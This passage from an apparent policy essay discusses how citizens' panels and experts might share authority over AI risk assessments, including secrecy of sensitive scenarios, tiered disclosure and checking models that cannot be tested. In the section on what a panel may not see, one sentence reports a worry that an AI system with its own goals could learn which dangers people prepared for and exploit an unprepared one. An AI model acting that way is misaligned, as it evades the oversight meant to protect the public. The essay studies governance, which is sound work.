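Other concerns have no associated rate. Troxell and colleagues suggest that the most important harms from AI may build up slowly and affect who holds power, how far people depend on institutions, and public life in general. They think the public should help decide what the analysis counts as a serious consequence, but they don't want to turn every concern into a number or put technical questions to a popular vote. They accept that experts have a privileged role in technically demanding work.

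This is close to the division of authority in the table, but their paper is an argument, not a test of a procedure. It gives no rule for deciding when an unmeasured harm should outweigh a measured one. Merging everything into a single score would bring back the blurring critics fear, and in California a concern as vague as "peace of mind" helped opponents dismiss an entire ranking. Listing the unmeasured harms beside the numbers would avoid that, but someone would still have to weigh them without a formula.

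### What a panel may not see

Residents near an incinerator can read its whole risk assessment without making the incinerator more dangerous, but a detailed account of how AI could help attackers might itself help them. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that an AI system with its own goals could learn which dangers people had prepared for and choose one they hadn't. They conclude that some scenarios should stay private, although their procedure has the agency publish its account after each round.

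Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would get the general findings and trusted technical bodies would get the detailed scenarios and sensitive figures. They thought that information about a model's structure might often be more useful to share than the exact values of its inputs, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. They also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a danger in good faith before a safeguard exists.

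For the decision about doubt, a panel may need to know only which harms the model covers, the range of its estimates, how much the experts disagree and which assumptions matter most. It doesn't need instructions for an attack. But members can't correct a scenario they can't see. The hospital manager on the panel may know that the backup computers share a power supply with the main ones, but never learn that the model assumes they don't.

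The panel could choose a few specialists to inspect the secret material and report back. As at Hanford, this would reassure outsiders only if they trusted the specialists. Even then, it would not fully replace open criticism, because a few specialists will miss things that thousands of readers might have noticed. They may also begin to think like the modellers after months of working among them.

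Secrecy also makes it easy for developers to hide an embarrassing assumption. The 1996 committee said that anyone who restricts participation must justify it, and the same rule could apply here. A developer that wanted to withhold part of a model would have to explain to an independent reviewer what harm publishing it might do.

### Models that nobody can check

Geologists can't watch a waste repository for 10,000 years, but they can check their models by drilling into the rock and measuring how water moves through it. AI risk modelers have much less evidence to check their models against.

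This strengthens the case for separation but weakens one advantage of leaving probabilities to experts, because the experts may all share a mistake that nobody will discover from experience. A panel can't correct that mistake by voting, but it can insist on hearing from at least two teams that don't share staff or funders, and on seeing where their results differ.

Besides sensitivity analysis, the workshop paper suggests asking different experts for the inputs and checking whether the same ones matter most each time. A model that passes this test is consistent but may still be wrong.

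A more practical suggestion is to list every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. They could then see which assumptions to recheck when new information arrives. In the cyber example, the list might include that the 0.4 depends on hospitals installing security updates within a month. A panel member can ask whether hospitals do this without understanding Monte Carlo simulation, and the panel member's wishes needn't affect the answer.

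The modellers would have to update the list often. Workshop participants generally agreed that important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should trigger a revision, and that a fixed timetable would not be enough. Such frequent updates are difficult to combine with a citizens' panel, whose members need weeks to learn the subject and have jobs to return to.

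The workshop participants saw a trade-off between participation and effectiveness. Involving many people can make a decision more legitimate, but it also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small specialist body can act faster, but people may not trust it, and it may struggle to get the information it needs. The participants didn't recommend one arrangement for every purpose.

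The slow and fast decisions can go to different bodies. A panel could meet once a year to review the list of harms, the limit and the rule about doubt. A small technical body could apply them to each new AI system within days. This would fail if a system raised a danger that the panel had not considered, because the technical body would have no limit to apply. The panel would need to decide beforehand what happens in that case. Under its strict rule, the developer would have to wait until the panel met, even if the danger later turned out to be imaginary.
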